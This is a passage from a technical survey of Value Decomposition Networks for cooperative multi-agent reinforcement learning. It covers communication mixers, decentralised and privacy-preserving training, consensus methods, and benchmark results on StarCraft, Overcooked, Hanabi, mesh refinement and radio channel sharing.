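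This arrangement is a coordination graph with an edge between the agents. Agent 1 would have to consider agent 2's best reply to each of its actions, as agents do in Guestrin and colleagues' work. VDN's guarantee therefore holds only when messages do not depend on the actions the agents are currently choosing.

### Training messages without a global state

Researchers have chosen VDN for communicating agents because it needs no global state. Zhang and colleagues trained TMC with QMIX's mixer on StarCraft but used VDN for two grid worlds because "no global state is available during training". In one, three predators chase a randomly moving prey. In the other, five agents must reach five landmarks. In both, obstacles block movement and cut off communication between agents on opposite sides.

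TMC with VDN's sum earned on average 1.24 times the reward of the other methods in the first task and 1.35 times in the second, with about a third of their communication. Two of those methods, VBC and a version with unlimited messages, also used the sum. The results therefore show the benefit of reusing old messages when new ones fail to arrive. They do not show the effect of the sum, because the comparison included neither TMC with another mixer nor VDN without messages.

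The losses that VBC, TMC, MAIC and NDQ add need only histories, messages and actions. With the sum as mixer, none of these methods would need a state. MASIA is different. Its encoder learns partly by reconstructing the global state $s$ from the summary $z$ of all the agents' observations:

$$L_{rec} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|g(z) - s\|^2\big]$$

Here $g$ is a network used only in training. MASIA therefore needs the state even when it uses VDN's sum. Its other loss trains the summary to predict later summaries from the agents' actions, which doesn't require the state. A trainer without a state could keep that loss and reconstruct the joint observation instead, but the summary would then contain nothing about conditions that no agent has seen.

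*Exponential Topology-Enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces state reconstruction with a comparison between messages. Its method, ExpoComm, is meant for teams of up to about 100 agents. In the version that sends the fewest messages, the agents have a fixed order, and each sends one message per step to the agent 1, 2, 4, 8 or more places further along, with the distance changing from step to step. Because each agent combines the messages it receives with the information it already has, information from any one of 100 agents can reach all the others in about seven steps. This takes 100 messages per step, instead of the 9,900 needed if every agent sent a message to every other agent.

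After enough steps, all agents' messages should reflect the same overall situation. The contrastive loss rewards this. It treats messages from two agents at the same step as a matching pair, and messages from steps further apart than the spreading time as non-matching:

$$L_{con} = -\log \frac{\exp(m_i^t \cdot m_j^t / \tau)}{\exp(m_i^t \cdot m_j^t / \tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{20} \exp(m_i^t \cdot m_k^- / \tau)}$$

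The messages are scaled to length 1, so each product measures the similarity of two messages. The $m_k^-$ are 20 non-matching messages, and $\tau$, set to 0.07, controls how sharply the loss separates them from the matching one. If all messages are identical, the loss is $\log 21 \approx 3.04$. If the matching pair has a similarity of 0.9 and the others 0.5, the loss is about 0.06.

The loss makes messages agree within a step and differ between distant steps, but it does not ensure that they are useful. Messages containing only the current step number would satisfy it, so the TD loss is still needed to make them relevant to the task.

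Li and colleagues tested the contrastive loss with QMIX's mixer on maintenance planning, where each agent decides whether to inspect or repair one component of a large structure. The "state" in this benchmark is all the agents' observations joined together, so training used no information that would be unavailable to a VDN trainer. With 50 components that deteriorate in related ways, ExpoComm with one message per agent scored 43.8% above an expert's rule of thumb, while QMIX without messages scored 24.8% above it. With 100 such components, ExpoComm scored 19.2% above the rule and QMIX 40.2% below it, but these scores varied widely between runs. On offshore wind farms, the two methods were nearly equal.

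In a second benchmark, ExpoComm used independent Q-learners and trained the messages to predict the state, so the published runs don't test the contrastive loss with VDN's sum of agent values. But the loss doesn't depend on the mixer, so VDN could use it without other changes.

### Mixers that depend on who received a message

VDN gives every utility a weight of 1 whether or not the agents' messages arrived, which can misdirect credit. For example, robot 1 might take hold of a crate and call robot 2 to help lift it. If the call fails, robot 2 doesn't come and the team earns nothing. Robot 2's utility can take account of the missing message, but robot 1 can't detect that its call failed. The shared TD error then lowers robot 1's utility for taking hold of the crate, even though the radio caused the failure.

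*Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Krishnamachari, 2026) introduces CLOVER, a method whose mixer depends on which messages arrived. CLOVER simulates a radio channel on which agents compete to transmit and obstacles weaken the signal. Each agent chooses both an ordinary action and whether to transmit. Messages arrive one step later, so the messages an agent receives cannot depend on the actions its teammates are currently choosing.

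The mixer passes utilities along the links on which messages arrived. In its simplest form, with one linear layer, it computes

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i \Big( w_i\, Q_i + \xi_i \sum_{j \to i} Q_j \Big), \qquad w_i, \xi_i \ge 0,$$

where $j \to i$ means that agent $i$ received agent $j$'s message. Agent $j$'s utility then has a total weight of $w_j$ plus $\xi_i$ for every teammate $i$ that its message reached. If all $w$ are 1 and all $\xi$ are 0.5, an agent whose message reached two teammates has a weight of 2, and one whose message was lost has a weight of 1. The full mixer adds further layers. Since no weight is negative, each agent can still choose its own best action.

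Hu and Krishnamachari prove that this mixer can represent functions that QMIX's cannot. It can do so simply because it receives an extra input, and QMIX's mixer could also represent more functions if it received a list of the successful links. Hu and Krishnamachari acknowledge that being able to represent more functions does not guarantee better learning.

They compared CLOVER with VDN and QMIX, each with and without messages from TarMAC, an earlier method in which receivers use attention to weigh incoming messages. CLOVER had the best final results in all four settings, over five runs each. On the small predator-prey grid, all the communicating teams, including TarMAC with the sum, needed about 13 steps to reach the prey. The differences were larger with four predators on a ten-by-ten grid:

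| Agents and mixer | Steps to reach the prey |
|---|---|
| QMIX without messages | 25.0 ± 0.9 |
| TarMAC's messages with QMIX's mixer | 43.0 ± 0.7 |
| CLOVER's agents with QMIX's mixer | 21.4 ± 0.8 |
| CLOVER's agents with CLOVER's mixer | 19.7 ± 0.1 |

CLOVER kept about two thirds of its advantage over QMIX when it used QMIX's mixer, so most of the advantage came from how the agents send and process messages. The remaining third came from the new mixer. Some of that third may not be due to the communication links, because the new mixer also receives each agent's observation and treats all agents alike regardless of their order.

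In a second task, at least two lumberjacks have to stand next to a tree to fell it. With unreliable messages, TarMAC with the sum failed to find a good policy, even though VDN without messages did about as well as QMIX on the smaller grid. Hu and Krishnamachari attribute this to the combination of lost messages and difficult credit assignment. But TarMAC's messages also made QMIX much worse in the predator-prey task, so the sum may not be the main problem. The experiments did not include CLOVER's agents trained with a plain sum, which would have tested this directly.

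CLOVER's mixer also needs the global state, because it computes each agent's weights from the state and that agent's observation. A trainer without a state could compute them from the observation alone, and the weights would still be non-negative and depend on which messages arrived. The reported gains come from the version with the state, so they may not carry over to a version without it.

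## Can VDN be trained without a central trainer?

VDN can be trained without a central trainer, because the shared TD error is all an agent needs from its teammates to update its network. The gradient of the summed loss shows that the rest of the update comes from the agent's own network, history and action. The agents can therefore exchange single numbers instead of sharing their observations.

For each replayed step, agent $i$ computes

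$$c_i = \gamma \max_b Q_i^{\theta^-}(h_i', b) - Q_i^{\theta}(h_i, a_i)$$

and sends it to all its teammates. Every agent then adds up the numbers and the team reward:

$$\delta = r + \sum_i c_i.$$

In the earlier update with two robots, robot 1 would send 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.4 and robot 2 would send 0.9 × 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.3. Both would then get 1 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.7, the same TD error that the central trainer computed. Each would raise its own utility by 0.17.

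Agents with separate networks get the same result as central training if they start from the same weights, replay the same steps and update their target networks at the same time. Agents that share one network would also have to add up their gradients, which contain far more data than a single number.

*Optimizing Wireless Resource Management and Synchronization in Digital Twin Networks* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to three radio base stations that divide limited spectrum between serving users and keeping a virtual copy of the network up to date. Each station trains its own Q-network on the summed Q-values and the team reward, with no central network. The stations scored up to 28.96% higher than independent Q-learners, but those learners trained on local rewards, so part of the gain may come from the team reward rather than from summing the Q-values.

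### Hiding the numbers

The numbers $c_i$ can still reveal something about an agent's experience, because the agent computes them from that experience. In *Privacy-Engineered Value Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gohari, Hale and Topcu (2023) designed a version of VDN for agents whose experience is confidential, such as self-driving cars, whose records can show where their owners live and worship.

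The agents need only the sum of the $c_i$, so they compute it by additive secret sharing:

1. Each agent turns its number into a whole number, keeping five decimal places in the main experiment.
2. It splits the result into random shares that add up to it modulo a large number $p$. It keeps one share and sends one to each teammate.
3. Each agent adds up the shares it now holds and broadcasts the total.
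4. Every agent adds up the broadcast totals, modulo $p$, and converts the result back.

Suppose three agents have the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and $p$ is 100:

| | Share held by agent 1 | Share held by agent 2 | Share held by agent 3 | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's number | 40 | 75 | 86 | 1 |
| Agent 2's number | 13 | 58 | 31 | 2 |
| Agent 3's number | 90 | 27 | 89 | 6 |
| Broadcast total | 43 | 60 | 6 | 9 |

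Agent 2 receives 75 from agent 1 but learns nothing from it, because every value from 0 to 99 was equally likely. In a team of two, however, each agent can find its partner's number by subtracting its own from the sum. In a larger team, all the other agents would have to pool their numbers to find the last one.

An outsider might also learn about an agent's past by watching how it acts, since neural networks can memorise parts of their training data. Gohari and colleagues therefore train each network with differential privacy. The agent limits the size of the gradient from each replayed episode and adds random noise before updating its weights. This bounds how much any one episode can affect the trained network. In their experiment, changing one episode could raise the probability of any training outcome to at most $e^{2.90} \approx 18$ times its original value, plus 0.00049.

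They tested the three layers of protection on a small StarCraft map with three units on each side:

| Protection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Agents exchange the numbers openly | About the same as central VDN |
| Agents also use secret sharing | About the same as central VDN |
| Agents also train with differential privacy | About 80% of central VDN's |

The versions without noise also beat independent Q-learning. Secret sharing barely reduces performance because its only error comes from rounding. The noise made training unstable, so Gohari and colleagues saved network weights with high win rates and penalised later training for moving away from them. They reported only one level of differential privacy on one easy map, so it is unclear how much a stricter guarantee would reduce performance.

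### Agents that can reach only their neighbours

Both exchanges above require every agent to reach every other agent, which robots with short-range radios may not be able to do. Varela and colleagues designed distributed VDN for agents that can communicate only with their neighbours in a network whose links may change between episodes.

The agents estimate the team's TD error by consensus, which means repeatedly averaging with their neighbours. Agent $i$ starts with its own TD error $\delta_i$ and replaces it with a weighted average:

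$$\delta_i \leftarrow \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\,\delta_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \max(d_i, d_j)} \text{ for each neighbour } j.$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of neighbours agent $i$ has, and the agent gives its own value the remaining weight. An agent can compute these weights after asking its neighbours how many neighbours they have. Averaging leaves the total unchanged, so if the network is connected, all the values approach the mean. Each agent then multiplies its value by the number of agents, $n$, to estimate the sum.

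Suppose three agents in a line have local terms of 1, 2 and 6. The middle agent has two neighbours, so each link has a weight of 1/3. After one round, agent 1 has 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 1.33, agent 2 has (1 + 2 + 6)/3 = 3, and agent 3 has 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 4.67.

| Rounds | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Estimates of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3, 6, 18 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 3 | 4.67 | 4, 9, 14 |
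| 2 | 1.89 | 3 | 4.11 | 5.67, 9, 12.33 |
| 3 | 2.26 | 3 | 3.74 | 6.78, 9, 11.22 |
| 5 | 2.67 | 3 | 3.33 | 8.01, 9, 9.99 |
| 10 | 2.96 | 3 | 3.04 | 8.87, 9, 9.13 |

The mean is 3 and the sum is 9. After the first round, the remaining error shrinks by a third each time.

Varela and colleagues use only one round per update, so agent 1 would train on 4 and agent 3 on 14. Stopping after one round can also reverse the direction of an update. If the local terms were −3, 0 and 6, the sum would be 3, but agent 1 would estimate it as −6. Agent 1 would then lower a utility that central VDN would raise.

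Changing the network between episodes reduces these errors but does not remove them. Three agents can form four connected networks: three lines and a triangle. In the triangle, one round gives the exact sum. If all four are equally likely, agent $i$'s average estimate is

$$0.75 \sum_j \delta_j + 0.75\,\delta_i.$$

Each agent therefore gives its own error twice the weight of a teammate's. With one round per update, the method falls between VDN and independent Q-learning.

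The sum of these local terms also counts the team reward once per agent. If each agent's local term were $r/n + c_i$ instead, the sum would equal VDN's $\delta$.

### Agreeing on shared weights

Agents of the same kind would normally share one network. Without a central trainer, each has its own copy, and the copies drift apart as the agents learn from different experience. Varela and colleagues address this with gradient tracking. Besides its weights $\theta_i$, each agent keeps an estimate $z_i$ of the team's average gradient. At update $k$ it computes its own gradient $g_i^{k}$ and then

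$$z_i^{k} = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, z_j^{k-1} + g_i^{k} - g_i^{k-1},$$

$$\theta_i^{k} = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\theta_j^{k-1} - \eta\, z_i^{k},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The first line averages the neighbours' estimates and adds the change in the agent's own gradient. Since averaging preserves the total, the $z_i$ always add up to the sum of the latest gradients. The second line pulls the copies together while moving them along the estimated team gradient. In practice the agents pass $z_i$ to Adam instead of using a fixed step.

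This variant needs three exchanges per update, for TD errors, gradient estimates and weights. The gradient and weight exchanges are large. For instance, a gated recurrent layer with 128 inputs and 128 units has about 100,000 weights, so each agent would send its neighbours about 200,000 numbers for that layer alone.

### How distributed VDN performed

Varela and colleagues compared their methods with independent Q-learning and central VDN on ten tasks. Three are versions of level-based foraging. The next three tasks have agents guard a landmark against an opponent, spread out over several landmarks, or chase a prey. The last four use MARBLER, a simulator of robot teams. Each method had ten runs of five million steps on each task. The table gives the highest average return at any evaluation during training, and higher is better throughout:

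| Task | Independent | Distributed VDN | Central VDN | Distributed VDN with gradient tracking | Central VDN with shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, easy | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Foraging, medium | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Foraging, hard | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Adversary | 9.26 | 10.05 | 8.82 | 8.66 | 8.73 |
| Spread | −135.81 | −137.44 | −144.05 | −131.62 | −141.45 |
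| Tag | 23.00 | 31.41 | 18.33 | 15.99 | 23.18 |
| Arctic Transport | −43.51 | −37.56 | −30.93 | −49.50 | −28.55 |
| Material Transport | 12.81 | 18.07 | 21.82 | 17.32 | 21.94 |
| Predator Captures Prey | 130.72 | 133.02 | 125.10 | 124.36 | 125.27 |
| Warehouse | 21.99 | 28.74 | 23.65 | 29.54 | 28.79 |

By the paper's count, distributed VDN matched or beat central VDN on six of the ten tasks, and the version with gradient tracking beat independent learning on five. But a method that approximates central VDN is best judged on tasks where central VDN clearly beats independent learning. Without shared weights, these are mainly Arctic Transport and Material Transport, where distributed VDN closed 47% and 58% of the gap between independent learning and central VDN. In foraging, gradient tracking closed 61% to 69% of the gap between independent learners and central VDN with shared weights.

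Gradient tracking performed worse than independent learning on Arctic Transport. In that task, two drones guide two ground robots, so pulling their networks towards the same weights is a poor fit.

The results in which distributed VDN outperformed central VDN should be interpreted with care. In the Adversary, Spread and Tag tasks, distributed VDN used recurrent networks, but the independent learners and central VDN without shared weights did not. Agents see only part of the environment in these tasks, so memory may explain some of the difference. The high score in Tag also came from an unusual strategy. Two predators ran off the edge of the map, which made the prey stop moving, and the third bumped into it repeatedly. The prey's policy was fixed and had not been trained against this behaviour.

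The MARBLER tasks are also an imperfect test of learning without pooled data, because every agent receives the whole team's observations, although agents still don't know each other's actions. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a decentralised training scheme for a related method but tests only central training, so that communication limits don't confound the results.

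### What the agents still have to share

Accurate consensus can take many rounds. In a line of 20 agents with the same weighting rule, the slowest part of the error takes about 84 rounds to halve. If the line never changed, the agents could get the exact sum much faster by passing a running total to one end and sending the result back, which takes 38 messages. Consensus is more useful when the agents don't know in advance who their neighbours will be. Secret sharing needs only a few rounds, but it takes 20 private messages for five agents and 380 for twenty, plus a broadcast from each agent.

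Sending only the $c_i$ may also save less bandwidth than it seems to. A central trainer needs each observation only once, but the $c_i$ depend on the current weights, so the agents must send new ones whenever they replay a step. If they replay 32 stored episodes after each new one, they replay each episode about 32 times on average. In Sunehag and colleagues' grid worlds, each agent would then send about 32 numbers per step to each recipient, instead of an observation of 75 numbers. The saving is much larger for camera images.

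As in central VDN, the agents must also replay the same moments. Varela and colleagues give every agent the same long list of random buffer positions before training starts. Gohari and colleagues' method broadcasts the positions to the agents before each update. Either way, all the buffers must store the same episodes in the same order.

Finally, every agent needs the team reward, which may depend on information that no single agent has. *Distributed Multi-agent Meta Learning for Trajectory Design in Wireless Drone Networks* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) trains drones that serve as flying base stations, and the drones do not share states, actions or strategies. The team's reward is the fraction of users that the drones serve, but each drone has information only about the users it is currently serving, so the drones need some way to get the team's total. In *Joint User Association and Beamforming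 in Multicast MmWave MIMO Networks* (2026), base stations exchange their local observations to compute the reward, which gives up the privacy that exchanging only the $c_i$ would preserve.

Each agent needs only a share of the reward, provided the shares add up to the total. An agent with share $r_i$ can send $r_i + c_i$, and the sum is still $\delta$. *Networked Agents in the Dark* (Varela, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) similarly uses individual rewards, with agents learning an approximate team value by communicating locally. In the warehouse, no robot knows whether it helped with a delivery, so the loading bay would have to announce each point to all five robots.

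## How well does VDN perform against other methods, and where is it used?

Nearly all published comparisons train VDN centrally and in simulation. Its rank among other methods depends on the task and the training procedure. For example, in the cooking game Overcooked, VDN did worse than independently trained policies in one study and better in another.

### StarCraft battles

Rashid and colleagues assembled SMAC's 14 battles as a shared test for teams that train centrally and act separately. Each agent sees within 9 distance units of its own unit and can shoot enemies within 6. The team earns reward for damaging enemies, killing them and winning, so it receives feedback throughout a battle. The researchers trained every method five times on each map, against the game's AI on the "very difficult" setting. Unlike VDN, QMIX used the global state.

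The table gives the median percentage of battles won near the end of training. In most map names, the numbers are unit counts and the letters stand for unit types.

| Map | Agents | Independent Q-learning | COMA | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 2 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| 2s3z | 5 | 75 | 43 | 97 | 99 |
| 3s5z | 8 | 10 | 1 | 84 | 97 |
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 21 | 31 | 91 | 97 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 | 34 | 7 | 97 | 97 |
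| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 | 7 | 0 | 21 | 58 |
| bane_vs_bane | 24 | 99 | 64 | 94 | 85 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | 49 | 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 | 45 | 0 | 91 | 87 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| MMM2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 69 |
| corridor | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Averaged over the maps, QMIX won 65% of its battles, VDN 53%, independent Q-learning 31% and COMA 18%. The whole gap between QMIX and VDN comes from four maps (3s5z, 2c_vs_64zg, 27m_vs_30m and MMM2). On the other ten, both methods averaged 64%.

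Team size alone does not explain VDN's failures. VDN won 97% of battles with ten Marines against eleven, but none with 27 Marines against 30. It also won 94% with 24 agents on bane_vs_bane, although independent learners won 99% there, so that battle needs little joint training. On MMM2, ten agents control three types of unit, one of which heals the others. 2c_vs_64zg has only two agents, but each has up to 70 actions. In the ablations on three of the four maps, much of QMIX's lead came from weights computed from the global state.

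VDN handled long manoeuvres well when rewards were frequent. On the 3s_vs_5z map, three Stalkers have to keep retreating and shooting for at least 100 steps, and VDN won 91% of the battles. A scripted team that always attacks the nearest enemy won no battles on that map, though it won 90% on the much easier 2s3z.

### Other kinds of task

Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, compared nine methods on 25 tasks with a shared reward. For each family of tasks, they tuned every method on one task and then trained it five times on each task in the family. VDN trained for two million steps on the particle and foraging tasks and for four million on StarCraft and the warehouse. Methods that cannot reuse old steps from a replay buffer trained for ten times as many steps.

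The table shows one or two tasks from each family. IPPO trains each agent's policy separately and uses no global state, while MAPPO adds a value network that receives the global state during training. The scores are the highest average returns during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Independent Q-learning | VDN | QMIX | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles: Speaker-Listener | −18.36 ± 4.67 | −15.95 ± 2.48 | −11.56 ± 0.53 | −13.10 ± 3.50 | −10.68 ± 0.30 |
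| Particles: Tag | 22.18 ± 2.83 | 24.50 ± 2.19 | 31.18 ± 3.81 | 19.44 ± 2.94 | 18.52 ± 5.64 |
| StarCraft: MMM2 | 13.69 ± 1.02 | 18.49 ± 0.31 | 18.40 ± 0.24 | 11.37 ± 1.15 | 17.78 ± 0.44 |
| Foraging: 2 agents, 8 × 8 grid | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.96 ± 0.07 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Foraging: 4 agents, 15 × 15 grid, 3 items | 0.54 ± 0.18 | 0.38 ± 0.13 | 0.15 ± 0.06 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
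| Warehouse: 4 robots, tiny map | 0.72 ± 0.37 | 0.80 ± 0.28 | 0.30 ± 0.19 | 31.82 ± 10.71 | 49.42 ± 1.22 |

VDN's best results were in StarCraft, where it matched the top method on four of the five maps by the researchers' significance tests. It even matched QMIX on MMM2, where it had won only 1% of its battles in the earlier comparison. This comparison measured return rather than wins, and a team can earn much of the return by damaging enemies without winning. Still, VDN's earlier failure on that map may have been partly due to training settings.

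The particle tasks are simple movement games on a plane. VDN fell furthest behind QMIX in Speaker-Listener, where one agent has to tell another where to go, and in Tag, where predators chase a prey together. Papoudakis and colleagues conclude that a sum of the agents' individual values is mostly a poor fit for the team's value in these tasks.

In foraging, VDN reached the maximum return on the eight-by-eight grid, even though lifting each item required both agents. Unlike Gupta and colleagues' hunts, this benchmark does not penalize failed attempts, so agents do not learn to avoid trying. On the 15-by-15 grids, where agents come across food less often, VDN's returns fell to between 0.15 and 0.38, while IPPO and MAPPO scored between 0.67 and 0.98.

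Rarer rewards hurt VDN even more in the warehouse, where robots get no reward until they deliver a requested shelf. VDN scored below 1 on all three warehouse tasks, while MAPPO scored between 21 and 49. IPPO also lacked the global state but scored between 20 and 32, and QMIX had the state but scored no better than VDN, so the missing state cannot be the main reason for VDN's low scores. The policy methods trained for longer, which may explain part of the difference. Papoudakis and colleagues also point out that utilities rarely rise above 0 when rewards are so rare. If the reward and all the utilities are 0, the shared TD error is also 0, and the agents learn nothing from that step.

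Every method shared some failures. In one two-agent game, the best joint actions earn 10 points and a safe one earns 2, but the agents can lose 25 points or more if they don't agree on which of the best ones to play. Agents trained with all nine methods learned to play it safe, scoring about 50 points over 25 rounds out of a possible 250.

### How the training method changes the ranking

One of the two Overcooked comparisons is in *JaxMARL* (2023), which introduces a library that runs both games and learners on graphics processors. Across ten runs, IPPO did better than VDN and independent Q-learning. *JaxMARL* left out QMIX and MAPPO because both agents see the whole kitchen in this version, so those methods' access to the state would have added nothing.

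The ranking of the methods changed when VDN was trained with a different procedure. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) introduces parallelised Q-learning (PQN), which does not need a target network or a large replay buffer. PQN runs many copies of a game at once and trains on the steps it has just collected. It keeps learning stable by rescaling the signals inside the network to a steady range.

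PQN computes its targets backwards from the end of each short stretch of play. Like Sunehag and colleagues' original learner, it mixes targets of different lengths, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the longer ones. With VDN's sum, the target at step $t$ is

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\Big[\lambda R_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\sum_i \max_b Q_i(h_{i,t+1}, b)\Big].$$

In the earlier example with two robots, the one-step target was 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. If the next step's target is 4 and $\lambda$ is 0.85, the new target is 1 + 0.9 × (3.4 + 0.45) ≈ 4.47.

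PQN's data is also nearly on-policy, the condition under which Wang and colleagues found VDN's values to be more stable.

Across ten runs of each method, VDN trained with PQN beat both PPO and VDN with a replay buffer in Overcooked, and it beat QMIX and MAPPO on nine maps of SMAX, a faster re-creation of the StarCraft benchmarks. On the hardest SMAX scenarios, it learned to coordinate in about 10 minutes, compared with an hour for QMIX. It also saves memory because it needs no replay buffer, which can fill a typical 10-gigabyte graphics card when there are 20 or more agents.

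Both VDN teams in Overcooked used the same sum, so the difference in their results comes from the training procedure. In SMAX, QMIX kept its usual training procedure, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the mixer from the effect of training. The SMAX result still shows that a well-trained sum can beat methods that use the global state.

Simple settings can also greatly affect performance. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) presents a benchmark for competing teams with different types of units, and its baselines include VDN trained with PQN. The researchers tested changes to each baseline's settings. Multiplying the reward by 10 gave the largest gain for both VDN and QMIX, while none of the changes they tried for the PPO methods passed their test. Scaling the reward may help because it makes the differences in value between actions larger relative to the errors of an untrained network.

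The length of training also affects which settings work. VDN's learning rate had fallen almost to zero by 40 million steps, so the researchers raised it again and let it decline until 250 million. The VDN team that entered the benchmark's tournament had trained for about 240 million steps, 60 times as many as Papoudakis and colleagues used for StarCraft. Unlike the QMIX team, it was trained with the enlarged reward, so a difference between the two teams' results would not be due to their mixers alone.

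Many comparisons give little attention to tuning VDN. *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition* (2025), for example, ran VDN and eight other baselines with the default settings from their published code. Common settings make a comparison more consistent, but they may suit some mixers better than others, as Marchesini and colleagues found when they tuned QMIX without the state.

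### Recent StarCraft results

SMACv2 varies the units and their starting positions from battle to battle, so agents cannot memorise one opening. Plain VDN was uncompetitive there in the experiments in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. QMIX also had trouble. QMIX sometimes learned quickly at first but often finished below the best methods, including in six of the nine scenarios.

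Xu and colleagues tested more directly whether addition was the problem. They restricted their continued-fraction mixer to adding up a separate function of each agent's utility. The restricted mixer did much worse than the full one, especially on 6h_vs_8z, where six Hydralisks face eight Zealots. They also varied the maximum number of agents whose utilities could interact. Allowing pairs to interact clearly improved results on 2c_vs_64zg and 3s_vs_5z, and allowing groups of up to six worked best on 6h_vs_8z. Deeper mixers did worse, possibly because they fitted coincidental interactions.

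In Rashid and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with VDN already won 91% of their battles on 3s_vs_5z. A task can therefore benefit from interaction terms even when summing the agents' individual values is good enough to win it.

Xu and colleagues also found that on 5m_vs_6m, VDN's Marines often split their fire among several enemies, which left their side outnumbered for longer, while Marines trained with the full mixer concentrated their fire. Given the same observation, VDN's agents assigned almost the same pattern of utilities to their actions, so they did not develop distinct roles. QMIX's agents behaved in much the same way, which fits the two methods' equal win rates of 70% on this map.

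More expressive mixers may have little advantage in StarCraft. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that SMACv2's payoffs are nearly monotonic because the benchmark inherits SMAC's reward design. The paper's method, MRVF, earned slightly higher returns than QMIX but won about as many battles. VDN can still fall behind QMIX, because a nearly monotonic payoff is not necessarily nearly additive.

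### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They have to play cards in the right order and can give each other only limited hints, so a good team needs conventions about what each hint means. In two-player games, VDN trained with PQN averaged 24 out of a possible 25 points and needed far fewer steps than MAPPO.

An earlier comparison, *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021), tested teams of two to five players and found that MAPPO's lead over VDN and IPPO grew with the number of players. During training, MAPPO's value network also saw each player's own cards, while VDN used only what the players could see. Other training conditions also differed because the paper took VDN's scores from earlier work.

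VDN has problems with conventions even without neural networks. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) used tables of values instead on six tiny games inspired by Hanabi, testing nine combinations of settings per method and averaging results over 32 runs. VDN solved four of the games, and independent Q-learning solved three.

A planner that used only information known to all the players solved all six. It decides in advance what a player would do with each card they might hold, so both sides know what an action means. The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of cards. With three actions, each player has 3² = 9 plans for two possible cards and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 for ten.

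### A team whose size keeps changing

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Mesh Refinement*, used VDN's sum to manage the mesh that divides space into cells in a physics simulation. Smaller cells give more accurate results but take more computation, so the simulation should use them only where something complicated is happening. Each cell is an agent that can stay as it is, split into four, or vote to merge with its neighbours. A simulation can have up to 1,024 agents.

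A cell that splits no longer exists by the time its decision leads to a reward, so separate learners would have no later experience from which to credit that cell. VDN's sum can still credit the decision because it can have a different number of terms at each step. Suppose a cell's utility for splitting is 0.5, and each of the four new cells has a best utility of 0.2. With no immediate reward and $\gamma$ at 0.9, the TD error is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, so the utility for splitting goes up. QMIX's usual mixer, by contrast, requires a fixed number of agents.

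The team's reward at each step is the logarithm of the ratio of the old error to the new one, minus penalties for using too much computation. If the error falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.1, the rewards before penalties are log 2 and log 5, which add up to log 10. This total depends only on the starting and final errors, so the agents have a reason to prepare for later steps.

The researchers compared the agents with rules that split any cell whose error exceeds a threshold. They tried seven thresholds and gave the rules the exact errors. An efficiency score combined accuracy and cost, with 0 for a mesh that is fine or coarse everywhere. The scores below are averages over 100 simulations of a moving wave:

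| Test | Best threshold rule | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| One level of splitting, 375 solver steps | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Two levels, 400 solver steps | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| One level, 2,500 solver steps | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Two levels, 2,500 solver steps | 0.43 | 0.73 |

The standard errors were at most 0.02. Across nine tests, including shapes and meshes not seen in training, the agents scored between 1.03 and 1.70 times as high as the best rule. They learned to split the cells along a wave's path before the wave arrived, while the rules reacted only to existing errors. Each agent also received information from surrounding cells through a graph network, so the gain can't be attributed only to summing the agents' values.

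### Sharing radio channels

Several researchers have used VDN for radio networks, where devices interfere with each other but have little time or energy for coordination. In *Value-Decomposition Networks based Distributed Interference Control in Multi-platoon Groupcast*, Guo, Wu and Zhang (2020) simulated four groups of vehicles that share two radio channels. The leader of each group chooses a channel and one of four power levels. The researchers chose VDN because it trains the leaders to cooperate but lets them act without further signalling. With VDN, message delivery failed less often than with random choices or with separate Q-networks adapted to changing teammates.

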